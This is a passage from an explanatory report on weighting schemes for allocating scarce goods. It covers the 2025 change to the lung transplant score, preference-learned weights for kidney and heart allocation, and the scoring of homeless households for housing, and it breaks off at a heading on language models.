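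On 20 November 2025 the Board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15%. It multiplied every other part of the score by 85/90 to make room. Each survival part fell from 25 points to 23.61, the points for children from 20 to 18.89, and the recently corrected points for type O from 5 to 4.72.

Two hypothetical candidates, P and Q, illustrate the effect of the new weights if nothing else changes. P earns 40% of the points available for factors other than efficiency and 30% of the efficiency points. Q earns 35% and 70%, respectively.

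| Weight on efficiency | P | Q | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 × 90 + 0.30 × 10 = **39** | 0.35 × 90 + 0.70 × 10 = 38.5 | P |
| 15% | 0.40 × 85 + 0.30 × 15 = 38.5 | 0.35 × 85 + 0.70 × 15 = **40.25** | Q |

P and Q switch places at a weight of about 11.1%. Q now gets the first offer, although P is just as ill as before and Q is no closer to the donor.

### A steeper scale for distance

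The Board also replaced the rating scale for distance, which has a larger effect than the change in weight. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the formulas needed to separate the two effects. The middle column below shows what would have happened if the Board had changed only the weight.

| Distance from donor | Original points (10%) | Original scale at 15% | New scale at 15% |
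|---|---|---|---|
| 0 miles | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 100 miles | 8.84 | 13.26 | 13.20 |
| 400 miles | 8.43 | 12.65 | 12.75 |
| 1,000 miles | 7.18 | 10.77 | 3.75 |
| 1,500 miles | 5.51 | 8.27 | 3.30 |

Under the original score, a candidate 400 miles from the donor led one 1,000 miles away by 1.25 points. The extra weight alone would have increased this to 1.88 points. With the new scale, the lead is 9 points, almost twice what a type O patient gets for blood type.

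Suppose the nearer of these two candidates is certain to survive the year without a transplant, and so has no waiting points, and the two are otherwise alike. Under the original score, the farther candidate came first if they were expected to survive less than about 275 of the next 365 days without a transplant. With the new weight and the old scale, the limit would have been about 244 days. Under the reform as adopted, it is about 102 days.

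The new scale can also cancel the effect of the new weight. On the original scale, P's 30% of the efficiency points corresponds to a distance of roughly 2,360 miles, and Q's 70% to roughly 1,060 miles. The new curve is nearly flat beyond 1,000 miles, so at those distances P would get 17% of the efficiency points and Q 25%. P would stay ahead, by 36.5 points to 33.4.

### What the models predicted

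The committee had two sets of simulations. The first kept the existing distance scale and varied the efficiency weight from 0 to 100%. More weight on efficiency shortened journeys, but also probably increased deaths on the waiting list and made access worse for type O candidates. The second tested three new distance scales. The OPTN (2025) minutes of 17 November summarise the results for each scale at its proposed weight.

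| Scale | Weight | Programmes among the first 25 candidates | Deaths on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points fall to 50% between 400 and 1,000 miles | 18% | 14 | Stable |
| Points fall to 25% between 400 and 1,000 miles (adopted) | 15% | 14 | Slight rise, within the margin of error |
| As adopted, but with full points for the first 100 miles | 10% | 15 | Starting to rise |

All three scales cut the typical journey by about 100 miles. Transplant rates barely changed for type O candidates and fell slightly for children and very short adults. The adopted scale lowered the rate for children the least.

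The expected gain was also small. In these simulations, the adopted option reduces the number of programmes near the top of the list from 16 to 14, compared with about 8 before 2023. If organisations skip people because the lists include many hospitals, this change leaves most of the cause in place.

A later analysis from Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University appears less favorable to the reform. It used the new policy to re-rank the candidates in match runs, and of all this work it comes closest to changing only the score while keeping the data fixed. Cleveland Clinic's *New Analysis Finds Geographical Differences in Access to Donor Lungs, Transplants* (2026) reports that 23.9% of the candidates in the top 10 under the previous policy dropped out of it. Type O patients lost more ground than others. This does not contradict the committee's simulation, which measured transplants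 over time rather than places on the list for a single donor. Someone who slips from ninth to twelfth on one list may still get lungs from the next donor.

The same analysis covers 3,917 candidates at 61 hospitals. It estimates that candidates in the West already had about 30% fewer suitable donors within effective reach than those in the Midwest, and that the reform widens the gap. It also finds that effective donor availability falls in every region. This fall does not necessarily mean fewer transplants, because the measure discounts donors by distance using the score's own scale, so a steeper scale lowers measured availability almost automatically.

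### The dispute

The lung committee did not want the change. On 17 November, its members were asked to choose between the three scales and no change for the time being. Twelve voted for no change, and the minutes record no votes for any of the scales. The vice chair then asked which scale they would pick if the Board insisted on acting. Nine chose the one the Board adopted, and three abstained. According to the Board's OPTN (2025) summary, the committee "unanimously expressed discomfort" with changing the score. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patients' group, calls this unanimous opposition, which is fair if the second vote is treated only as a fallback.

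The committee mainly argued that the problem was already shrinking. Out-of-sequence offers had fallen almost to their pre-2023 level without any new rule, perhaps because procurement organisations knew that HRSA was watching. Members also noted that most skipping happens near the top of the list, when few hospitals have had to answer, which would be odd if long lists were the cause. HRSA replied that organisations may expect a long list and go directly to a willing hospital. The committee preferred to pursue the few organisations responsible for most cases and to introduce changes the Board had already approved, such as better filters to remove hospitals that would refuse a particular donor.

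As evidence beyond the timing, HRSA's representative said that compliance had fallen in the Northeast and Midwest, where the 2023 score changed the lists most, but not in the West, where it changed them little. HRSA also pointed out that the simulations assume organisations follow the ranking, while about one lung in seven did not go to the person whose turn it was. Balancing urgency and survival in the score does not help a patient whom the organisation skips. This is a good reason to address skipping, but a weaker reason to do so by changing the score, since the Board never argued that nearness deserved more weight for its own sake. It used the weight to influence how procurement organisations behave, which puts patients far from donors at a disadvantage.

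Neeraj Sinha makes a similar objection in a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, calling the reweighting "the wrong instrument". Sinha would restore the original weights or, failing that, take all five points from children, reducing their 20 points to 15, and leave everyone else's points unchanged. Sinha says that no adult could outrank a child even then. The formulas do not support this, because an adult within days of death can earn nearly 25 points for urgency while a child in a stable condition earns almost none. The proposal would still protect the points for blood type and height, but by taking points from a small group with very high priority.

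Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital, worry about older patients with scarred lungs. These patients can deteriorate quickly, and they already rank lower because they are likely to die sooner after a transplant. They may depend on lungs from distant donors, for which they now receive fewer points. The doctors add that hospitals unwilling to send a team far away can already decline such offers. William Simmons, a Californian who nearly died waiting for a transplant, asked the Board to reverse its vote because patients like him would die.

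Many of the objections concern procedure. The Board used its emergency powers, which let it act before consulting the public. Yet the new score took effect only on 7 May 2026, more than five months after the vote, and Sinha argues that this delay shows there was no emergency. Seventeen patient organisations signed a letter of protest in April, and the Lung Transplant Foundation has since begun campaigning against the change with the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation.

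The public comment period is 20 May to 3 July, according to the OPTN (2026) summary of the Board's May meeting. Under the Board's resolution, the new temporary weights expire in May 2027, 12 months after taking effect, unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces them first.

Judging whether the new weights worked will be difficult. Skipping had been falling since August 2025, so a low rate after May 2026 could reflect either the new score or the earlier trend. OPTN plans to analyse the months of greater scrutiny separately from the months under the new weights. In June 2026 a Board member asked for public figures on skipping for each organ to help evaluate the lung change, but HRSA was still building the system to report them, according to the OPTN (2026) summary of that meeting. The effect on waiting-list deaths will take even longer to judge, because these deaths are rare and a small increase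 could be hard to detect quickly. Death counts also leave out the harm to patients who wait longer and reach surgery in worse condition.

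## Kidneys and hearts: weights learned from people's choices

The lung committee asked people which goals mattered more, but used its own judgment to set most of the weights. Some researchers would base the weights more on people's answers. They show people pairs of patients or policies, record their choices, and calculate the weights that best reproduce those choices. The calculation resembles the one that recovered implied weights from PROGRESA's ranking, except that these weights are meant for a rule that hasn't been written yet.

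### From choices to scores

The most common formula for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a positive score p. The chance that a person picks option i over option j is

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

An option with twice the score of its rival should therefore win two times in three. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, illustrate the fitting with three imaginary patients. A hundred people choose between each pair, and a computer finds the scores that best fit their answers. With patient A's score fixed at 1, B's is 0.57 and C's is 0.40.

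| Pair | People who chose the first patient | Prediction from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 63% | 1 / 1.57 = 64% |
| A or C | 72% | 1 / 1.40 = 71% |
| B or C | 58% | 0.57 / 0.97 = 59% |

The match is not exact because two adjustable numbers have to reproduce three percentages. Only the ratios between scores mean anything.

A high ratio means that people agree, but not necessarily that they care a lot. If all 100 people chose A over B, the best-fitting ratio would be infinite, even if each person only slightly preferred A.

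### Eight kidney patients

Someone who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to give one but is not a match. A kidney exchange finds groups of such pairs who can swap donors, and its software looks for the swaps that allow the most transplants. Several sets of swaps may tie for the maximum. For example, one patient might have blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients have type B and donors of type A. Only one of those two can swap with the first, and the usual software chooses between them arbitrarily. Freedman and colleagues used public opinion to break such ties.

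The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In a first survey, 100 people listed characteristics that should and should not affect who gets a kidney. Age was the most popular (80 people were for using it and 10 against), although the survey had mentioned it as an example. Health-related behaviour such as drinking came next (53 to 5), followed by general health (44 to 9). Having dependants was far behind (18 to 5), and the researchers kept only the top three.

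In the second survey, 289 other people chose between imaginary patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk once a month or five times a day before their diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. These three traits make eight profiles and 28 pairs, and each person judged all 28.

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
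| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Skin cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Skin cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

The researchers also fitted a version in which each characteristic multiplies the score by a fixed amount. Being 70 divides the score by about 11, frequent drinking by about 8, and skin cancer by about 3. The published table lists six of this version's scores beside the wrong profiles, but once these are corrected, both versions rank the profiles in the same order.

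The software uses the scores only to break ties. It first finds the largest possible number of transplants, counting every patient equally, and then chooses the solution with the highest total score among those that reach that number. No patient's profile can therefore justify doing fewer transplants. Freedman and colleagues imposed this limit because nobody in the survey had compared, say, two patients of one kind with three of another.

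They ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching. About 62% of pairs found a match with or without the scores. The rate was about the same for every profile without the scores, but with them, young, healthy, light drinkers found a match nearly twice as often as old, heavy drinkers with skin cancer. The scores raised the match rate for the top three profiles and lowered it for the bottom three. Almost all of the change was among pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. Other pairs usually found a match whatever their profile.

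The researchers then replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993, keeping the profiles in the same order, and match rates hardly changed. The sizes of the scores, and not just their order, can matter only when two solutions differ by more than one patient. For example, a patient with the first profile and one with the last have a higher combined score than two patients with the second profile under the survey's scores (1.003 to 0.472), but a lower one under the evenly spaced scores (1.993 to 1.998). Such cases evidently had little effect in the simulation.

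This result is reassuring only because the scores are used just to break ties. If the software instead maximised the total score, one patient with the top profile would outweigh four with the second. Freedman and colleagues point out that the survey doesn't support such a weighting, since it measured how often people preferred the top profile, not how strongly.

### Hearts: choosing between results

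*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) argues that questions about pairs of patients confuse means with ends. Someone may pick a younger patient in the hope of gaining more years of life, but they are guessing what a rule based on that choice would achieve. The researchers instead asked about results for the whole US heart transplant system. In one question, the second option offered 0.7 more years of life per donor heart and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than the first, but 95 fewer transplants a year, and 55 fewer for patients from poor communities.

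The method assumes that each person judges the options by a weighted sum, and it uses each answer to rule out some possible weights. Suppose there are only two outcomes, each scored from 0 to 1. Option X scores 0.8 and 0.3, and option Y scores 0.4 and 0.9. The options tie when the first outcome has a weight of 0.6, so a person who prefers X must give that outcome a weight above 0.6. A second question, whose options tie at a weight of 0.8, narrows the range again. The principle is the same with six outcomes, and the software chooses each question based on earlier answers. People needed about 40 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74.

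The researchers circulated the survey in academic communities, and 26 people completed it. The table shows the average weight on each outcome and the standard deviation, which measures how much people differed.

| Outcome | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | **0.37** | 0.17 |
| One-year survival of patients who get no transplant | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Share of patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
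| Transplant rate for patients with type O blood or many antibodies | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplant rate for patients from poor communities | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Short distance from donor to recipient | 0.04 | 0.04 |

These weights apply to outcomes rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the 0.04 for distance depends on the range of distances the researchers allowed for.

Each person then answered ten more test questions. Their own fitted weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 91.2% if a miss by less than 0.1 on the weighted score counts as correct. Zilberstein and colleagues also tested three language models, GPT-5.4 mini, Mistral 7B and GPT-6 Luna, on the 13 people who had explained some of their choices in writing. The models received those explanations and the earlier answers, so they could in principle have used reasoning that does not fit a weighted sum. They predicted 65% to 73% of the test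 answers. Adding the person's fitted weights raised this to 72% to 79%, but the weights alone predicted 82.3%.

A further trial suggests why the explanations did not help. It used the fitted weights for clear cases and the language model only for close ones, and it still did worse than the weights alone. So when the models' answers to close cases differed from those given by the weights, the models were wrong more often than right. People's answers to close questions may be partly random, in which case their stated reasons would be of little use in predicting them. The evidence is thin, since 13 people answered only 130 test questions, and the best language model got just four fewer right than the weights did.

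The researchers next looked for the policy that scores highest on the average weights. Using US records from early 2019, they calculated which allocations would have been best with perfect foresight, then trained a neural network to imitate those allocations without knowing the future. They then simulated the rest of 2019. The table compares the result with current US policy and with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years.

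| | Current policy | Most years gained | Learned policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years gained per donor | 4.53 | **10.21** | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | **87.6%** |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | **50.3%** |
| Transplant rate, type O or many antibodies | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | **60.0%** |
| Transplant rate, poor communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | **67.3%** |
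| Average miles | 610 | 745 | 731 | **322** |
| Weighted score | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | **0.466** |

The learned policy reaches 95% of the best possible score, compared with 66% for current policy. The simple rule reaches 92% without consulting anybody, so about nine tenths of the improvement comes from giving hearts to the patients who would gain most from them. The other weights affect who receives the hearts. Compared with the simple rule, the learned policy gains about a tenth of a year less per heart, but raises the transplant rate by 5.4 percentage points for patients from poor communities and by 3.3 points for those who are hard to match. These results all depend on the predictions of years gained, which no simulation can confirm.

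### Poorer or sicker?

Poor people tend to be in worse health, so what looks like sympathy for the poor in a survey may really be sympathy for the sick. The city office in the opening example would need to tell the two apart, because it scores health need and economic vulnerability separately. Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, measured the two preferences one after the other.

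Dutch adults were asked to choose between two health programmes for two groups. One group could expect 74 years of healthy life and the other 62. Programme A always added 7 years for the healthier group and 3 for the other. Programme B added 3 years for the healthier group, while its gain for the other group fell from 8 years to 2 over seven questions. The median person still chose B when it gave the worse-off group 5 years, but switched to A when it gave them 4. That person would accept a total gain of 8 years instead of 10 to narrow the gap between the groups.

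In the model behind the study, a small gain to the worse-off group counts for this many times as much as the same gain to the better-off group:

(income weight of worse-off / income weight of better-off) × (74/62)^ε

Here ε measures aversion to health inequality. In the first round the groups had no description, so the income weights were equal and the researchers could infer ε from the point where a person switched. The median ε was 5.36, which makes a year for the worse-off group worth 2.58 years for the better-off group. The second round repeated the questions but called the groups "Poorest Fifth" and "Richest Fifth". The researchers attributed any change in a person's switching point to income.

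Among people whose answers allowed an estimate, 51.7% gave no weight to income itself, 30.6% favoured the poor and 17.6% favoured the rich. So about half of these people gave priority to the poorest fifth only out of concern about health.

The two numbers can favor different groups. Suppose one policy gives a year of health to the poorer half of the population and another gives two years to the richer half. Someone with the median ε and no income weight prefers the first, by 2.58 to 2. If the same person gives the poor an income weight of 0.4 and the rich 0.6, the 2.58 falls to 1.72 and they prefer the second.

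The main results come from 472 of the 1,101 people who finished the survey. Robson and colleagues excluded the others for misunderstanding the questions, rushing, or giving answers that were inconsistent or fitted none of the study's categories. Older, poorer and less educated people were more likely to be excluded. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and education, but could not correct for any difference in views between people who struggled with the survey and similar people who did not. The unlabelled questions always came first, so practice or fatigue may explain some of the changes in the second round.

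### A test with a known answer

Weights fitted to real choices are hard to check because nobody knows the true weights. Nowak (2026) avoided this problem in *AllotNet*, a model for deciding which households should get humanitarian aid first, by inventing a population and fixing its values in advance. The invented people belong to eight moral types, each with its own weights on seven criteria, and their answers to a simulated survey produced about 98 million usable choices. Nowak is keeping the criteria secret until 2030 so that they do not influence people who take the real survey.

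The model fits eight sets of weights. It uses facts about the person, such as language, country and speed of answering, to calculate how far each set applies. With a single set of weights and two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

The model ranked the seven criteria correctly, and its overall weights were almost perfectly proportional to the true ones. It was less good at sorting people into types, scoring 0.67 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It predicted 70.6% of individual choices, and Nowak attributes the errors mainly to randomness built into the population. The model passed all 16 checks fixed in advance, although Nowak acknowledges that two of them were less strict than their titles suggest.

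The test favoured the model because the invented people chose by adding up weighted criteria and some random noise, which is very nearly what the model assumes. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work for people who choose in other ways. The real survey will also produce only several thousand comparisons for each group of participants. Nowak has not yet trained the model on real answers, and plans to compare it with a statistical method better suited to small samples.

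Zilberstein and colleagues ran a smaller test of their method, with invented weights and deliberate errors in the answers. When the errors were large, the recovered weights could miss the true ones by several times the intended margin of 0.05, though they were still closer than those from a rival method.

Even correct weights may not put the people they favour first. Nowak simulated a $12 million aid budget for 400,000 invented households, and only 384 of the 1,000 that ranked highest on the moral weights received aid. The planner ranked each possible aid package by how much weighted need it removed per dollar, and dividing by cost changed who came first, as it did with the tax audits. Larger households cost more to support, but the formula doesn't count how many people a package helps. One household that ranked 281st and lacked 97% of what it needed to live on got nothing. Another that ranked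 221,544th and lacked under 6% got a package because $40 was enough to close its gap.

### What averaging hides

Respondents to the heart survey disagreed most, relative to the average weight, about patients with type O blood or many antibodies. The average weight was 0.10 and the standard deviation was 0.16. Since weights can't be negative, a few people probably cared a great deal about these patients and many hardly at all, so the average describes neither group. Similarly, the median in the Dutch survey was neutral, even though some people favoured the poor and others favoured the rich.

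Averaging people's weights can also put someone first whom none of them would have chosen. Imagine that the city office has one place and asks two people for their weights. One cares only about health need and picks Ana, who has 90 points for it. The other cares only about economic vulnerability and picks Ben, who has 90 points for that. If the office averages their weights, Dev comes first with 70 points, ahead of Ben with 65 and Ana with 60.

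Dev is a sensible compromise, since both people ranked him second. Zilberstein and colleagues defend averaging on similar grounds, because it yields the policy with the highest total when everyone's own weighted scores are added together. But the highest total can still include a large loss to a few people. Nowak cites a related result about fitting one Bradley-Terry score to people whose preferences differ for reasons not included in the model. The scores then behave like a Borda count, a voting method that awards points for every rival an option beats, and the winning option may seriously harm a minority.

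Keeping separate weights for separate groups, as AllotNet does, makes the disagreement visible but does not settle it. Nowak's planner still ranks households with a single set of weights, and somebody has to decide how much each group contributes to that set.

### Values about a whole policy

Suppose two people, one of them your cousin, each need help, and two identical parcels are available. You want each person to get one. If someone asks only who should get the first parcel, you cannot answer without knowing who will get the second. Flanigan and Si (2026) prove in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that in cases like this, no number of such questions will reveal how much you care about equality.

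If you give equality a weight of 0.9 and family loyalty 0.1, equality gives you no reason to prefer either person for a given parcel, so you choose your cousin every time out of loyalty. A standard fitting method will then put all the weight on family loyalty and give your cousin both parcels. That scores 0.1 by your own weights, while one parcel each scores 0.95. Similarly, if someone wants one group to get slightly more than half of the help, every answer can favour that group, and the fitted rule then gives it everything.

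This objection applies to the kidney survey because nobody asked its 289 participants about match rates. A person could prefer the 30-year-old in every pair and still object to a system in which some older patients find a match only about half as often as some younger ones.

The heart researchers avoided part of the problem by asking about results, because a transplant rate for poor communities already describes the whole policy. But a weighted sum always treats a higher rate as better. Someone who wants poor and rich communities to have equal rates cares about the gap between the two rates, which was not among the six outcomes. Flanigan and Si suggest first asking people to state their priorities in words, then using those priorities to interpret their choices. They have only outlined this method.

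### When people cannot choose

Some people may have no definite weighting of two values for a survey to find. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people talked through choices between kidney patients, and found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20. One participant had to choose between a patient who had a dependant and would live 10 more years and a patient who had no dependants and would live 20 more years. The participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision".

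Flanigan and Si distinguish this kind of conflict from indifference by adding up the reasons for each option separately. In an invented example, the reasons on the two sides of a choice between saving your mother and saving a thousand strangers might total 0.50 and 0.48, while those for two pieces of rubbish might total 0.03 and 0.01. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference, which is 0.02 both times, so it treats the two choices as the same. Slightly improving one option can reveal which kind of choice it is. An indifferent person will take the slightly better piece of rubbish, but adding one more stranger will not help you decide whether to save your mother.

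If a survey forces people to choose, they may choose at random, go by the value they care about most, or favour whoever resembles them. In simulations of these three habits, the error in the fitted weights was 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. The resulting decisions were usually still good, losing at most 2.6% of the value at stake on average, but the worst single cases lost between 17% and 39%.

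The simplest remedy is to let people say that they cannot decide. In one of Flanigan and Si's simulations, this also made learning faster. After 100 questions the error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 when answers were forced, on a scale where the maximum is 2. However, the simulated people reported their indecision honestly, and real people might use the option to avoid a tiring question. The heart survey offered "too close to call", which people chose in 12 of the 260 test questions, but the researchers treated it as a near-tie, so they could not distinguish someone torn between two grave losses from someone who did not mind.

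A defender of weights could rightly say that somebody has to get the heart and that any rule for choosing will trade one value against another, but this does not mean that the people surveyed accept the trade. Where many of them report conflict, officials could draw lots or ask a named person to decide, without presenting a fitted weight as the public's view.

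## Housing for homeless people: official scores and language models

More than a thousand communities in North America have taken their weights from a ready-made questionnaire, the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), rather than from a survey of the public. US federal policy requires homelessness services to consider vulnerability when they allocate scarce housing, and the questionnaire turns vulnerability into a number. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Street-Level AI* that a worker with little training can ask the questions, which cover housing history, health and social support. A fixed scheme then converts the answers into points.

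The points place each household in a priority band. For single adults, 0 to 3 points means low priority, 4 to 7 medium, and 8 or more high. In St. Louis records from 2021 to 2024, 89 of 325 single adults were in the high band. Caseworkers still have some discretion over who gets a place.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, call the tool "now-disfavored" and cite evidence of racial bias and weak predictions. It also relies on people telling a stranger frankly whether they misuse or sell their prescribed painkillers, for example, or exchange sex for money. Anyone who hides such things may get fewer points and a lower place.

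### Adding up three predictions

In 2020, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, replaced the questionnaire with a tool that uses records the county already holds, such as jail, court, child welfare and mental health records. The old interview depended on "the person's memory and trust", according to the county's *Allegheny Housing Assessment*. The new tool predicts whether three events will happen in the next 12 months if the person stays homeless: a mental health inpatient stay, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits. The county treats all three as signs of harm and bases a single risk score on them.

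The simplest way to combine three predictions is to add them. The sum is how many of these three kinds of event a person can expect during the year. Adding the predictions weights them equally, so a jail booking counts as much as a psychiatric admission. In this invented example, three people need the same flat, and the last three columns show the sums of their percentages under different weights.

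| | Mental health stay | Jail booking | Four or more emergency visits | Plain sum | Jail counts double | Emergency visits count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gus | 40% | 5% | 20% | **65** | 70 | 85 |
| Hana | 10% | 35% | 15% | 60 | **95** | 75 |
| Ivan | 5% | 8% | 45% | 58 | 66 | **103** |

Gus gets the flat when all events count equally. Hana gets it if a jail booking counts double, and she overtakes Gus once it counts about 1.17 times as much as the other events. Ivan gets it if emergency visits count double.

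The county has counted different events in different tools. *The Allegheny Homelessness Tool*, a CSDA poster on an early design, includes a fourth prediction, contact with substance use services, which the county dropped from the 2020 tool. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020) describes a related tool for mental health housing that predicts inpatient stays and emergency visits but not jail bookings, which in effect have a weight of 0. In the example, dropping jail bookings would move Hana from second place to last, with 25 points against 60 for Gus and 50 for Ivan.

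In 2025 the county added a prediction of homelessness, meaning a stay in a shelter or contact with street outreach workers. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2026) reports that this happened to about 32% of the people whose records trained the updated model. The figure was 23.9% for frequent emergency visits, 15.6% for jail bookings and 12.1% for mental health stays. The most common event would probably have the most influence if the predictions were simply added together. If the models explain the same share of the variance in each outcome, the homelessness predictions have about twice the variance of the mental health predictions. They would then influence the total more despite having the same weight, as with the dean's staff ratings in the opening section.

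The mental health outcome also counts only inpatient care paid for by Medicaid, so it misses people with severe illness who are never admitted. As in the hospital programme, recorded care is a proxy for illness.

### Fewest returns to homelessness

Allegheny's predictions describe what may happen to people who stay homeless, but they do not measure how much a given service would help. Kube, Das and Fowler (2019), in *Allocating Interventions Based on Predicted Outcomes*, therefore chose instead to minimize the number of households that return to ask for help within two years. The Kenyan study involved a similar choice between need and benefit.

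Kube and her colleagues used records from a large US metropolitan area. For each household, a model estimated the chance of a return after each of four services:

- emergency shelter
- transitional housing, which offers up to two years in shared premises with a caseworker
- rapid rehousing, which offers up to two years of help with rent
- homelessness prevention, which gives short-term help to people about to lose their homes

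For each week, the researchers then reassigned the households that had entered the system, keeping the number of places in each service the same.

An exchange can reduce the expected number of returns even if it harms one household. Suppose moving one household out of transitional housing raises its chance of returning from 50% to 55%, and giving its place to a second household lowers the second's chance from 60% to 40%. The expected number of returns falls by 0.15, so the program makes the switch.

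Over 166 weeks and 5,095 households, the expected number of returns fell by 27%, from 2,227 (about 44% of households) to 1,624 (32%). But 1,662 households, nearly a third, went to a service in which they were more likely to return than before. Another 1,690 went to one in which they were less likely to return, and their chances fell by more in total than the others' rose. The rest kept the same service.

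The households that lost out were mostly better off already. Their average income was $1,410 a month, compared with $849 for those that gained. The two groups differed most in where they had lived before they asked for help.

| Previous home | Lower chance of returning | Higher chance of returning |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency shelter | **48%** | 22% |
| Street, car or other place not meant for living in | **48%** | 32% |
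| Rented home, no subsidy | 3% | **60%** |
| Owned home, no subsidy | 0.4% | **64%** |

Unlike the ranking by gain in Kenya, this one seemed to favour the poor, probably because the program gave many prevention places to people who were already homeless. Only 24% of households that received prevention had returned, compared with 56% of those that went to emergency shelters, so prevention looked like the best service for nearly everyone. But prevention is meant to help people keep their home, so it doesn't fit someone who is already sleeping in a car.

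*Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes* (Kube, Das and Fowler, 2023) later corrected this by letting the program offer prevention only to households that local services would have considered for it, about three quarters of the total. The expected number of returns among 10,043 households then fell from 2,855 to 2,611, a drop of 8.5%. The paper gives 5.57% because it compares the new prediction with the 2,765 households that actually returned. The share of households left worse off was also smaller, at 21%. The records and the model's inputs changed too, so the eligibility rule may not explain the whole difference. Still, much of the 27% in the first study probably came from assignments that no service would have made.

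Both results also depend on guesses about how households would have fared in services they did not use. Caseworkers did not assign people at random, and the families they sent to prevention may have been more stable in ways that were not recorded.

The researchers tried capping the increase in any household's chance of returning at five percentage points. In the first study, the cap reduced the number of returns avoided from 603 to 323, and 972 households were still slightly worse off. In the later study, it made little difference to the total. Unlike a weight, the cap rules out a six-point increase for one household however much other households would gain.

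### Strict classes and fixed shares

Many services divide people into classes before they rank anyone. Moon and Guha compare two ways of sharing B places among such classes. Under strict priority, everyone in the first class gets a place before anyone in the second. If the places run out partway through a class, its members have equal chances. For class i, with n_i people, the chance of a place is

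- 1, if there are enough places for class i and every class above it
- (B − number of people in higher classes) / n_i, if the places run out in class i
- 0, if the higher classes use up all the places

Under the other rule, which Moon and Guha call weighted prioritisation, each class gets a fixed share of the places:

chance for class i = the smaller of 1 and (w_i × B) / (n_i × W)

Here W is the sum of all the weights. Unlike the weights in a score, these weights are shares of the budget, so people in a class with a large weight can still have poor chances if the class has many members. Suppose 160 people in families and 40 single adults compete for 20 places, and the weights are 0.7 for families and 0.3 for single adults. Families get 14 places, which gives each person in a family a chance of about 9%. Single adults get six places, which gives each of them a 15% chance.

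Moon and Guha's main claim is that strict classes can make the relative gap between groups arbitrarily large as places become scarce. In a simple example, 100 refugees are all in the first class and 100 other people are all in the second. The fixed shares in the table are 0.7 and 0.3.

| Places | Strict classes: refugees / others | Ratio | Fixed shares: refugees / others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
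| 150 | 100% / 50% | 2 | 100% / 45% | 2.2 |
| 110 | 100% / 10% | 10 | 77% / 33% | 2.3 |
| 101 | 100% / 1% | **100** | 70.7% / 30.3% | 2.3 |
| 50 | 50% / 0% | No finite ratio | 35% / 15% | 2.3 |

Under strict classes, the second class loses every place that is cut until it has none left, so its chances approach zero while those of the first class stay at 100%. Under fixed shares, both groups lose places in proportion, so the ratio between them stays the same unless there are enough places for everyone in one of the classes. With 150 places, refugees cannot use all of their share, and Moon and Guha's basic version of the rule leaves the five spare places empty.

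The gap grows without limit only if one group is absent, or nearly absent, from the first class. If ten refugees swapped classes with ten of the others, the ratio under strict priority would rise to 9 as the number of places fell to 100, and stay there. With fewer places than that, first-class members of both groups compete for the same places, so each further cut reduces both groups' chances by the same proportion.

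This limit applies to Moon and Guha's example, which uses shelter counts published by the City of Toronto. They put families first and single adults second, then compare refugees with everyone else. Refugees are more often in families, but both groups include families and single adults. With permanent housing for 5% of the shelter population, strict priority gives refugees a 5.5% chance of a home and others a 4.4% chance. The difference is only about one percentage point, but it makes refugees 26% more likely to get a home. Fixed shares of 0.7 for families and 0.3 for single adults reduce that figure to 13%. Strict priority already gives every home to families, so the 26% would not rise if the city had even fewer homes.

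Moon and Guha argue that officials tend to notice the small difference, whereas people in the queue may notice the ratio. An official could reply that single adults would get more places only because some families got none. Fixed shares are easier to defend when people in different classes have similar needs, or when a city wants to ensure that no class is shut out. They also change who loses out when demand suddenly rises. If more families arrive, single adults lose places under strict priority, but under fixed shares the families compete with one another.

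### Language models and real case records

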